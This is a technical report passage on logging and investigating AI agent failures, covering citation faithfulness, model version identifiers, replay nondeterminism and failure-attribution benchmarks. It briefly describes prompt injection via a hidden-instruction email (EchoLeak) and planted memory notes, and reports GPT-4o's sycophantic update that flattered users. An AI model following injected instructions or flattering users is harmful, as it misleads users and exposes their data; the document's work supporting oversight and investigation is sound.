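A source can be cited, retrieved or used without being the other two. A harness may retrieve a long document but pass only part of it to the model, which affects how well the model can cite it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent and found that the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 0.45 to 0.58 when the model saw more of each source's text.

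A response can also draw on a source without citing it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The search results supported most claims in answers based on web searches, but some claims matched pages that the search had returned and the answer never cited. A log of citations alone would omit those pages.

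Some claims have no outside source because the model learned them in training. Amani and colleagues found that claims without support in the search results tended to be less reliable. The source field therefore needs a "no source found" option, or the software may fill it with the nearest document.

### The current manual and the superseded copy

Suppose the agent's letter cites section 12 of the policy manual and includes a link. The office had published a new edition on 2 February, which cut the appeal period from ten weeks to eight. But its search tool reads an index, a copy of the documents prepared for searching, and nobody had refreshed it since January, so the agent's search returned the old section 12. The model counted ten weeks from the original decision, dated 17 February, and calculated a deadline of 28 April instead of 14 April.

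The new edition has the same web address as the old one, and the agent copied that address from the index into the letter. Anyone who follows the link now sees the eight-week rule.

| Relation to the letter | Superseded copy | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Yes, through search | Yes, at its web address, but not through search |
| Retrieved | Yes | No |
| Placed in the context | Yes | No |
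| Cited | No | Yes |
| Causally responsible | Probably, but this needs a test | No, because the model never received it |

An investigator who checks only the citation will probably conclude that the model misread the rule or miscounted the weeks. The office might then rewrite the system prompt or switch to another model, while every caseworker still gets the ten-week rule from the index.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) The letter's citation links to a genuine and relevant page but meets none of these three conditions.

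### What a source record needs

| Field | Entry for the manual search | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Document identifier | Policy manual, PM-07 | A way to find the document if its title or address changes |
| Version or digest | January index copy, with its digest | Which edition the search returned |
| Passage | Section 12, with the text as returned | Whether the tool returned the rule itself or only text near it |
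| Time of retrieval | 16 March 2026, 10:42:01 UTC | Whether the new edition was already out |
| Query | "appeal deadline" | Whether a better search would have found the right rule |
| Access rights applied | The caseworker's account; nothing withheld | Whether permissions hid the current edition |

The log must record both the version and the time of retrieval. The search took place in March, so the time alone would suggest that the agent read the February edition.

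Many web pages have no version number, and their owners can change or delete them at any time, so a digest of a page can't replace a saved copy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses input from 23 experts to propose what reports of security incidents involving agents should contain. For external data, it recommends recording a version number, or the data itself if it has no versions or the agent can change it.

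Access rights can explain wrong answers as well as leaks. If the office had put the new edition in a folder the caseworker's account couldn't open, the search could have returned the old one even from an up-to-date index. The fault would then lie with whoever set the permissions. Pustozerova and colleagues also recommend listing the sources the agent could access, whether or not it used them.

The audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's files and emails, records the resources Copilot accesses. According to Microsoft's documentation, the log's "AccessedResources" property can give each resource's identifier, address, name, type and sensitivity label. It also shows whether Copilot read, created or changed the resource, whether the action succeeded and which policy, if any, blocked it.

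That is a good record of access, but the properties listed for each resource don't include the document's version, the passage or the search query. In the benefits office, such an entry would show that the assistant had read the manual, but not whether it had read the ten-week rule.

The search tool or the harness should write the source record. If the model writes it, the record is just another citation and can be wrong in the same ways.

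### How often citations support their claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models 130 research questions and had them write reports with citations to web pages. Software extracted each cited claim, fetched the page and checked whether the link worked. Another model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table gives results for five of the 11 commercial models.

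| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicks on a few links and finds relevant pages has therefore learned little about whether the pages support the claims.

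Longer searches made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Throughout, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, though longer reports may also contain more obscure claims, which are harder to support.

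The judge marked a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left room for doubt, so these figures don't show how many claims were false. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, which may have linked some claims to sources not meant to support them. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. They didn't test agents that cite internal documents, as the benefits agent does, and all three companies have since released newer models.

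Other tests have produced quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. In DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality. The tests used different questions and scoring rules, so an investigator cannot rely on any single figure to decide how far to trust a particular citation.

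### Testing whether a source made a difference

Even a citation that supports its claim may not show where the claim came from. A model asked for the capital of Germany may draw the answer from its training, then look for a document that mentions Berlin and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The response would look the same if the model had relied on the document. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

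Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control:

1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer and added them to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for it.
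3. They asked the question again, with the original supporting passage still in place.
4. They checked whether the citation for that sentence had moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode.

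The citation moved for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%) in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 25 of 864 (3%) in a set based on other web pages. Rewarding models for correct answers didn't seem to help. Three search agents that other teams had trained this way from the same model did no better, although the test could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points.

The control was necessary because a raw count can be badly misleading. In another version of the test, the researchers added the words to a passage that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the added words, the figure was 100%, because the original answer already cited the passage, so the high count alone is not evidence of post-rationalisation.

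The words the researchers added meant that the altered passage did contain part of the answer, so the citations may also have moved simply because the model was following its instruction to cite the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but hadn't checked by hand how often it applied. Their test also concerns what caused the citation rather than what caused the answer, which didn't change in the Joker example.

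To find out what caused the date in the letter, the office would have to change the source and see whether the date changed. It could use the logged context to repeat the model call that requested the letter, several times with the old section 12 and several times with the current one. Each version needs several runs because a model can give different answers to the same input. If the model usually gives 28 April with the old text and 14 April with the current text, the old text caused the date in the letter.

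The test can miss a cause when two sources give the same wrong information. If a saved note also gave the appeal period as ten weeks, replacing the manual passage might change nothing, even though that passage alone would have produced the error. The office would then have to remove the note as well. Even with a good source record, the office cannot run these tests without the complete context and the same release of Larch.

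### Which party supplied each input

Source attribution also helps with security by showing who supplied each piece of text that the model read. Models can mistake text in a document for an instruction, and an attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content such as an email or web page. To trace such an instruction, an investigator needs a label on each part of the context naming its supplier, such as the office, the caseworker, the claimant or an outside website.

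A message's "role" doesn't identify who wrote its content. An email that the agent finds by searching an inbox typically arrives as a tool result, whether the sender was the head of the office or a stranger.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the Copilot vulnerability described earlier, which Microsoft has since fixed, shows why the difference matters. Ezell and colleagues conclude from the public information that Copilot's software neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped the harmful output. But they can't tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or recognised them as suspect and followed them anyway.

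These two explanations may need different fixes. Clearer labels in the context might help a model that confused the email with a request, but might do little for one that recognised the instructions and still followed them. The evidence listed earlier, especially any reasoning trace, could help investigators tell the two explanations apart, provided the log labels the email as coming from an outside sender. Ezell and colleagues also call for documentation of Copilot's defences and a log of changes to them, including the fix, so investigators can judge whether it removed the underlying problem.

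The log would also have to show which private files the model had in its context and where the output went. In an attack like EchoLeak, the instructions come from one party and the data from another. A source field that listed only the files would show which data was at risk but not who had asked for it.

Labels must stay attached to text when an agent rewrites or saves it. If a harness summarises a claimant's email together with the caseworker's instructions, the summary should carry the labels of both. An agent might also read a planted instruction in January, save it as a note and act on it in September. If the note's only label is "memory", investigators can't trace the instruction past the note. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend recording everything an agent reads and writes. They also warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices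 a slow-building attack.

A label can show that an outsider's text was in the context when the agent did something wrong, but that doesn't prove the text was the cause. Comparing the agent's behavior with and without the suspect email, as with the two manual passages, would give much better evidence.

Microsoft's audit log also has a field that shows whether Copilot detected an injection attack in a resource. This can help an investigator find the right email quickly, but "false" means only that the detector found nothing. If the field had relied on the filters that missed EchoLeak, it would have been "false" for the EchoLeak email.

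### File accesses missing from Copilot's audit log

For a time, Copilot's audit log left out some of the files that Copilot had read. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed the problem on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relied on the log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he describes asking Copilot to summarise a file. The log normally showed that Copilot had accessed the file, but it showed no access when he asked Copilot not to link to the file. The log could also miss an access by chance, without any such request.

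The fault looks like a confusion between two of the five relations. Copilot had retrieved the file and used its contents, but the log entry seems to have depended on whether the answer linked to it. This is only an inference from the pattern, because Microsoft gave no technical explanation in the replies that Korman quotes.

Korman reported the problem immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE number, which would have listed the fault in the public catalogue, because customers didn't need to install anything. When Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy, the company replied that it had rated the fault "important" rather than "critical", which put it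 below the threshold. On 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers.

According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had drawn attention to the problem before Korman's report, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes no specific harm, but missing log entries would make such harm hard to discover.

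Even with no fix to install, an organisation investigating a leak from June 2025 needed to know about the fault, because its old entries might be incomplete even if the update corrected future ones. If a file doesn't appear in a Copilot log from before 18 August 2025, an investigator can't conclude that Copilot didn't read it. The ordinary file-access record may not help either, because Pistachio notes that Copilot's accesses appear as Copilot interactions and not as the user opening the file.

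The fix appears to have worked. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which the writer asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record included the files that Copilot had reviewed. The article also reports a concern raised by the law firm Redgrave that, with more complete records, the other side in a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot had consulted, even briefly.

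Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found a separate fault in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool didn't log certain administrative actions, including some related to agent logging. An administrator might therefore have changed an agent's logging settings without leaving a record.

A customer can check the log for missing file accesses without seeing the supplier's code. The benefits office could create a test document containing a made-up fact, ask the agent about that fact without requesting a citation, then look for the document in the log. The office should repeat the test regularly, because a supplier can change how its product logs file access without telling anyone.

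## Version identifiers: which exact system answered

The version field in the thin record contains only "Larch", the name of a model family. It rules out other families but little else. The provider may have released several Larch models, and the office may have edited its system prompt the week before the letter went out.

### Family name, alias, snapshot, configuration

A good version identifier changes whenever the system it labels changes. The identifiers in common use differ widely in how well they do this.

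| Identifier | Example | What can change while the identifier stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Family name | Larch | Anything, including the model |
| Alias: a name that the provider can point at a different model | larch-latest | The model, and everything in the rows below |
| Dated snapshot: a name for one release of a model | larch-2026-01-15 | The office's instructions, tools and documents, and the provider's servers |
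| Full configuration: the snapshot and everything the office sets around it | Model, system prompt, tool definitions, search index, filters, sampling settings and harness release | The provider's servers |

(Filters are software that blocks or alters inputs and outputs. Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token.)

The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company changed the model behind "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so log records with that name from 5 October and 8 October refer to different models. An alias can also look like an exact version. For example, "gpt-5.6" routes requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in the GPT-5.6 family.

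It is hard to find out later which snapshot an alias pointed to on a given day. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asks when "gpt-4o" began pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. A reply lists which alias points to which snapshot but gives no start dates. Release dates don't settle it either, because OpenAI moves its aliases only after a delay, according to another thread, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

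The same thread quotes a promise OpenAI made in 2023 that it would not change a pinned model in ways "that impact the outputs". But providers sometimes repair a model without renaming it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images. If an agent misread a scanned decision letter on 24 September, a test under the same model name on 26 September would run on a different system.

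The harness can vary too. Hagar fixed the harness at release 0.85.1 but found this wasn't enough, because by default the software also loads any instruction files and extensions it finds on the computer. Two machines with the same release could therefore give a model different instructions. Hagar turned this feature off and logged what each session still loaded. A customer whose provider runs the harness has less control. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed a default in its hosted agent service so that compaction runs in the background. This change would not have appeared in customers' model names or prompts.

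### Requested and reported model names

The harness knows which model name it requested, and the provider's reply usually includes a model name as well. Hagar logged both because the requested name may not correspond to a stable model. Comparing the two also helps to show who made a change:

| Requested | Reported | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| larch-latest, in March and in April | larch-2026-01-15 in March, larch-2026-04-02 in April | The provider moved the alias |
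| larch-2026-01-15 in March, larch-2026-04-02 in April | The same as requested | The office changed its own settings |
| larch-2026-01-15 | larch-mini-2026-01-15 | Something redirected the request, perhaps a fallback for busy periods |
| larch-latest | larch-latest | Unknown, because the provider did not reveal the snapshot |

The first two rows look identical if the log has only the reported name, and the first row appears to show no change if the log has only the requested name. A firm that uses an alias can follow FINRA's suggestion to track which model version it used, and when, only if it stores the reported name with every call.

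The reported name is still the provider's own claim, and it identifies only the model. Three incidents in 2025 involved changes that customers could not detect from the names they saw.

### GPT-4o, April 2025: one name, two models

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

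| Date | Model behind the name | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier version | Original |
| 24–25 April | Either, as the update spread | Original |
| 26–27 April | Updated version | Original until late on Sunday 27 April |
| 28 April, for about 24 hours | Either, as OpenAI reversed the update | Changed to reduce the flattery |
| After the rollback | Earlier version | Not stated |

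A snapshot label on each response would have shown both the update and its reversal. A timestamp is a poor substitute because two people who asked the same question on 24 April could have reached different models. A digest of the system prompt would have shown only the change on Sunday night, which was an attempt to fix the problem, so an investigator with nothing else might have concluded that the problem began then.

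ChatGPT users had neither identifier, and OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update should not have affected developers who had requested a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, if OpenAI kept its promise about pinned models.

A snapshot label would not have explained why the model behaved differently. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the combination had made the model flatter users. It also found that saved memories made the flattery worse in some cases, so explaining a single reply would require the context as well.

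### Grok, May 2025: the same model with a new instruction

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. According to Newsday (2025), the posts were about topics such as baseball, video games and a photograph from a dog show. xAI said that an employee had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. and bypassed the company's code review process. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not disclose what the change was.

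xAI attributed the fault to a change in the system prompt, so an exact snapshot name would not have revealed it. A digest of the prompt would have revealed the change from the first affected reply, if the software computed it from the text the model received. A version number taken from the company's reviewed files might have stayed the same, because the change had bypassed review. The benefits office would have the same problem if a manager could edit the agent's live instructions without updating the approved copy.

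A digest on each reply would also have avoided confusion about the time of the change. xAI gave it as 3:15 a.m. "PST", which is 11:15 UTC, but California uses daylight time in May, so 3:15 a.m. on local clocks was 10:15 UTC. Anyone sorting the bot's replies into before and after the change could misplace an hour of them.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. That helps outsiders only if the published text matches the deployed text. After a later incident in which Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand.

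Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no disclosed system prompts for OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's frontier systems. Someone who uses these companies' finished products, rather than building an agent on their models, may therefore be unable to log the system prompt or its digest.

Ezell and colleagues classify both the GPT-4o update and the Grok change as "system factors", meaning problems in the parts of a system that stay the same from one use to the next. Such a problem can cause many similar incidents, so a good version identifier helps an investigator find the other people affected as well as explain the reported case.

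### Claude, August and September 2025: faults in the servers

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models.

| Fault | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which took longer to reach some platforms | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
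| A wrong setting on some servers made unlikely tokens more probable | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and obvious errors in code |
| New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, which turns code into instructions for a chip | Late August to 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Claude Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out; confirmed only for Haiku 3.5 |

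A customer's version records would probably have looked normal throughout. Anthropic describes no change to the models themselves, and a digest of the customer's own configuration would have been the same for good and bad answers.

The missing identifier was for the server group and its software release. Recording it with each request would have separated the misrouted requests from the rest and linked the corrupted output to one deployment. It would have helped less with the compiler bug, which appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time on the same software, so the identifier would have narrowed the search to a period and a type of server without showing which answers were wrong.

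Customers could themselves have logged whether they reached Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The second and third faults affected only Anthropic's own service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. With this field, an investigator could have discounted most of these explanations for a bad answer from Vertex AI.

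Anthropic also says that its privacy practices made the faults harder to investigate. Its internal controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations with Claude, particularly those not submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic says that it also lacked a clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. A label for the server group could have helped without weakening the privacy controls, because it contains none of the conversation.

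A benefits office therefore can't count on its provider's engineers to look up a bad answer. It needs its own copy of the exchange, and it has to decide whether it may share the claimant's details before it submits the exchange as feedback.

Some providers return a label for their side of the system. Replies from OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which Microsoft also offers, have a field called "system_fingerprint", which Microsoft describes as representing the backend configuration that the model runs with. If the fingerprint changes, a customer can infer that something on the servers is different, but not what. Agents may not receive the fingerprint, because the documentation describes it for Chat Completions, while GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through another interface, the Responses API. An office should log the fingerprint if it gets one, along with the provider's identifier for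 the request.

### A configuration digest

A full configuration is too long to copy into every log record, but its digest is short. The office would list the components, put the list into a standard form and hash it, as in the hash chain described earlier:

`configuration digest = hex(SHA-256(JCS(component list)))`

The table shows the office's configuration on the day of the letter and on 23 April, after staff refreshed the outdated search index. The digests are invented and cut to four characters.

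| Component | 16 March | 23 April |
|---|---|---|
| Model, as reported | larch-2026-01-15 | larch-2026-01-15 |
| System prompt | 51c8 | 51c8 |
| Tool definitions | e07a | e07a |
| Search index | 3fd2 | c615 |
| Filters | 88b1 | 88b1 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.2 |
| Harness | Release 4.8.1 | Release 4.8.1 |
| **Configuration digest** | **9b04** | **27ee** |

Comparing 9b04 with 27ee shows that something changed, but not what. The office also needs the two lists, which show that only the index changed.

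The office can use the lists to look for other claimants who received a wrong date. The shorter appeal period took effect in the manual on 2 February, so any run after that date with index digest 3fd2 could have used the old rule.

The Grok case shows why the software should compute the digest from the components it has actually loaded. The digest should exclude values that change with every run, such as the current time, because they would make every digest different and comparisons useless. Those values belong in the context log.

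#### Keeping what the digest names

If staff overwrote the January index when they refreshed it, the digest 3fd2 would prove that the agent had searched a different index, but not that this index gave a ten-week appeal period. Mahale, who proposes a specification for agent records, therefore accepts a digest in place of stored inputs and outputs only if the content stays retrievable for the whole retention period. The same condition makes sense for configurations.

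An identifier issued by a supplier can fail in the same way. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, which stored customers' agent instructions on its servers. *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026) describes a developer who still has a help bot's identifier but can no longer retrieve its instructions. A former colleague had written them by hand on OpenAI's website, and nobody kept a copy. Another customer in the thread recovered similar instructions, but only because their software had been sending traces to a separate logging service.

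OpenAI also scheduled a similar service to close. Customers could store a prompt and call it by an identifier and version number, so a log might contain only "pmpt_123, version 1". OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date and advises customers to move the text into their own code. For old log entries to remain useful, an office would also have to keep every past version and a table matching each one to its identifier.

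### Why identical settings can give different outputs

An investigator who has the whole configuration and the logged context can run a replay, which means sending the same input to the same model again, though the output may still differ.

Part of the reason is deliberate, because models usually choose each token with some randomness. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Even then, outputs can vary because of the way servers group requests:

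1. To save time, a server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy it is.
2. The size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds up numbers inside the model.
3. Computers round as they add, so the order can affect the result. With rounding to three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01.
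4. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference that small can change which one comes first. Every later token then builds on a different text.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in September 2025. Mahale reports that they sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs, which first diverged at the 103rd token. When they switched to software whose calculations don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

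The result comes from one prompt, and 80 different wordings may express far fewer different answers. Most replays of the benefits agent might well give the same date. But a model that reasons before it acts can easily write more than 102 tokens before it requests a letter, so a small difference could affect the request.

Only the operator of the servers can install the batch-independent software. An office that hosts an open-weight model could do so, though Mahale warns that the outputs can change again with a different type of graphics chip or a new version of the software. Mahale's specification therefore calls for recording the chip, the software versions, the model's numerical precision and whether the servers are batch-independent. When a provider hosts the model, the provider holds most of that information.

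Customers of hosted models have limited control over randomness. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a "seed" setting that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic" if the other settings stay the same. OpenAI (2023) warned that outputs could occasionally differ even when the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all matched. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the setting is now marked as deprecated in one interface and missing from the other. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or return token probabilities, which could have shown how close the model came to another answer.

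#### How many replays are enough

Even if a single replay gives 14 April, the model may still have produced 28 April from the same input. Mahale recommends first repeating the unchanged run to see how often the result varies on its own, then disregarding any effect smaller than that variation.

Rare faults take many attempts to reproduce. If a fault affects a share *p* of requests, and each attempt is independent, the chance that *n* replays all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic's misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests, so an investigator would have needed 373 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. At the 16% peak, 18 replays would have been enough.

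Replays within one conversation would not have been independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a conversation had reached the wrong type of server, its later messages were likely to go there too. After the fix, no number of replays would have reproduced the fault. Anthropic itself could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

### When the provider retires the model

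Most customers can no longer replay logged prompts on a hosted model once it shuts down. OpenAI defines shutdown as when a model stops accepting requests through its standard interface. It has scheduled the shutdown of the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 and the April 2025 snapshot of o3 for 11 December 2026, and of the two remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o for 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, shut down with the model they are based on.

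If the benefits agent had used that GPT-5 snapshot, investigators would have had less than nine months from the date of the letter to test it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Specialised variants get at least three months' notice, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee it.

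A replacement model's answers aren't evidence of how the old model answered, since the replacement may handle the same manual passage quite differently. The recommended replacement can also change. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedule listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, while the current version lists GPT-6.1 Sol.

Under Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act, a provider whose high-risk system is involved in a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Mahale says this rule has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article doesn't specify which records the investigation should use, and it may not cover the benefits agent.

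An office that expects a dispute should therefore check the model's shutdown date as soon as a complaint arrives. Once OpenAI sets a date, it includes it in the model list that software can request, so the office could automate the check. The office can then run its replays while the model is still available and store every output, including those that don't show the fault. With an open-weight model, the office can keep the model files and the software needed to run them.

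## Which fields let an investigator find the cause

Detecting a failure, locating its cause and deciding who is responsible take different evidence. Anyone can detect the benefits agent's mistake just by comparing the letter, which gives 28 April, with the current manual, which gives 14 April. An investigator locating the cause also needs the text that the search returned, which shows that the agent read the superseded section 12. The office can't assign responsibility without knowing whose job it was to refresh the search index and whether anyone was supposed to check the letter. The agent's log is unlikely to contain either fact.

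Failure attribution means locating the component and step that caused a run to fail. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well it works when parts of the log are missing.

### TraceElephant: 220 failed runs with and without inputs

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a coordinator and a fixed set of specialists, and SWE-agent is a single agent that repairs software. Software placed between each system and its model recorded every request and reply.

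Human experts then labelled the component and step responsible for each failure. They looked for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, which isn't always the first mistake. If a later component was supposed to catch an error but missed it, they labelled the missed check. Suppose the benefits office had a second agent that compared every deadline with the current manual. If that agent missed the wrong deadline, the decisive step would be its failed check, not the outdated search.

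Finally, an AI model received each trace and the correct answer to the original task, and tried to name the component and the step. Chen and colleagues repeated this with parts of the trace removed.

| What the AI model could see | Share of components identified | Share of steps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 0.54 | 0.17 |

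"Metadata" here covers the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and the system's design documents and code. This is much closer to a full configuration than to the times and model names the word usually refers to. The inputs are the complete context that each component received at each step.

Without the inputs, the model found the right step about a third less often, while its accuracy on components fell by only about 15%. Outputs and a general idea of what each component does are often enough to guess the component. Finding the step depends more on the inputs to that step. If the benefits office kept only outputs, its log would show that the model asked for a letter after the search, but not which appeal period it had read by then.

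An earlier benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains only outputs. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 failures and concluded that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of them from those records. Some records include snippets of the models' reasoning, but these don't make up for the missing context.

Even with full traces, the model named the right step only 30% of the time. That is far better than guessing, because the Captain-Agent and Magentic-One runs averaged 20 to 30 model calls, but it isn't good enough to act on without checking. Accuracy fell to 26% when the model didn't have the correct answer to the task. Letting it re-run the system from a suspected step, to see what would have happened otherwise, raised accuracy from 30% to 33%.

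Early mistakes can be harder to find than late ones. In Magentic-One, the model located 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run but only 8% of those that began in the first third. This is probably because early errors often stay hidden until something else goes wrong. A log that keeps full detail only for the last few steps could therefore lose the evidence for the failures that are hardest to trace.

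Some of the model's errors may be reasonable disagreements with the experts, whose own agreement was 0.64 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) when they first labelled the steps independently. They settled uncertain cases by discussion. The benchmark covers only three systems. The diagnosticians in the table are AI models, and an engineer who knows a system well might get more out of an incomplete log.

### TelemetrySuffBench: a wrong choice that surfaces later

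*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) avoids uncertain labels by planting the faults. In each run, a pipeline of nine kinds of component has to update one record, such as an order or a support ticket. In a faulty run, one component picks a reference to a different record. That record also exists, so nothing looks wrong at first. Several steps later, the system looks up the reference and updates the wrong record without any error. A final check finds that the result doesn't match the task. In the benefits example, the agent would have picked up another claimant's case number at the start and carried out every later step correctly on the wrong case.

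Zhu and Pu had five AI models examine 216 faulty runs and 96 clean ones. With the full trace, the models identified the faulty step in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs. A metadata-only version kept the type and status of each event, the names and arguments of tools, and the links between steps, but not the tools' results. With this version, the models could still tell faulty runs from clean ones almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, but they found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time.

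About 98% of these wrong answers gave the update of the wrong record as the cause, when it was only the symptom. In the benefits office, an investigator who made the same mistake would blame the letter system for sending the letter.

The detection score is less impressive than it looks because every faulty run ended in a failed check, and the metadata included that check's status. The benefits agent's run had no such check and all seven of its steps succeeded, so its metadata would look like that of any other run.

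Zhu and Pu got the same result with an "OpenTelemetry-compatible" version of the traces. This version kept only a small set of generic fields and left out content that OpenTelemetry's conventions allow teams to record if they opt in. The result suggests that a team that leaves content capture off could do as badly, but it doesn't show the same for a team that turns it on.

#### Removing one kind of content at a time

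Zhu and Pu also removed individual kinds of information from 144 of the faulty runs. With nothing removed, the five models found between 40% and 100% of the faulty steps.

| Information removed | What it contains | Faulty steps found |
|---|---|---|
| Decision content | Which reference each step chose | 0% for all five models |
| Provenance | Which record each reference stands for, and the documents retrieved | 9% to 66% |
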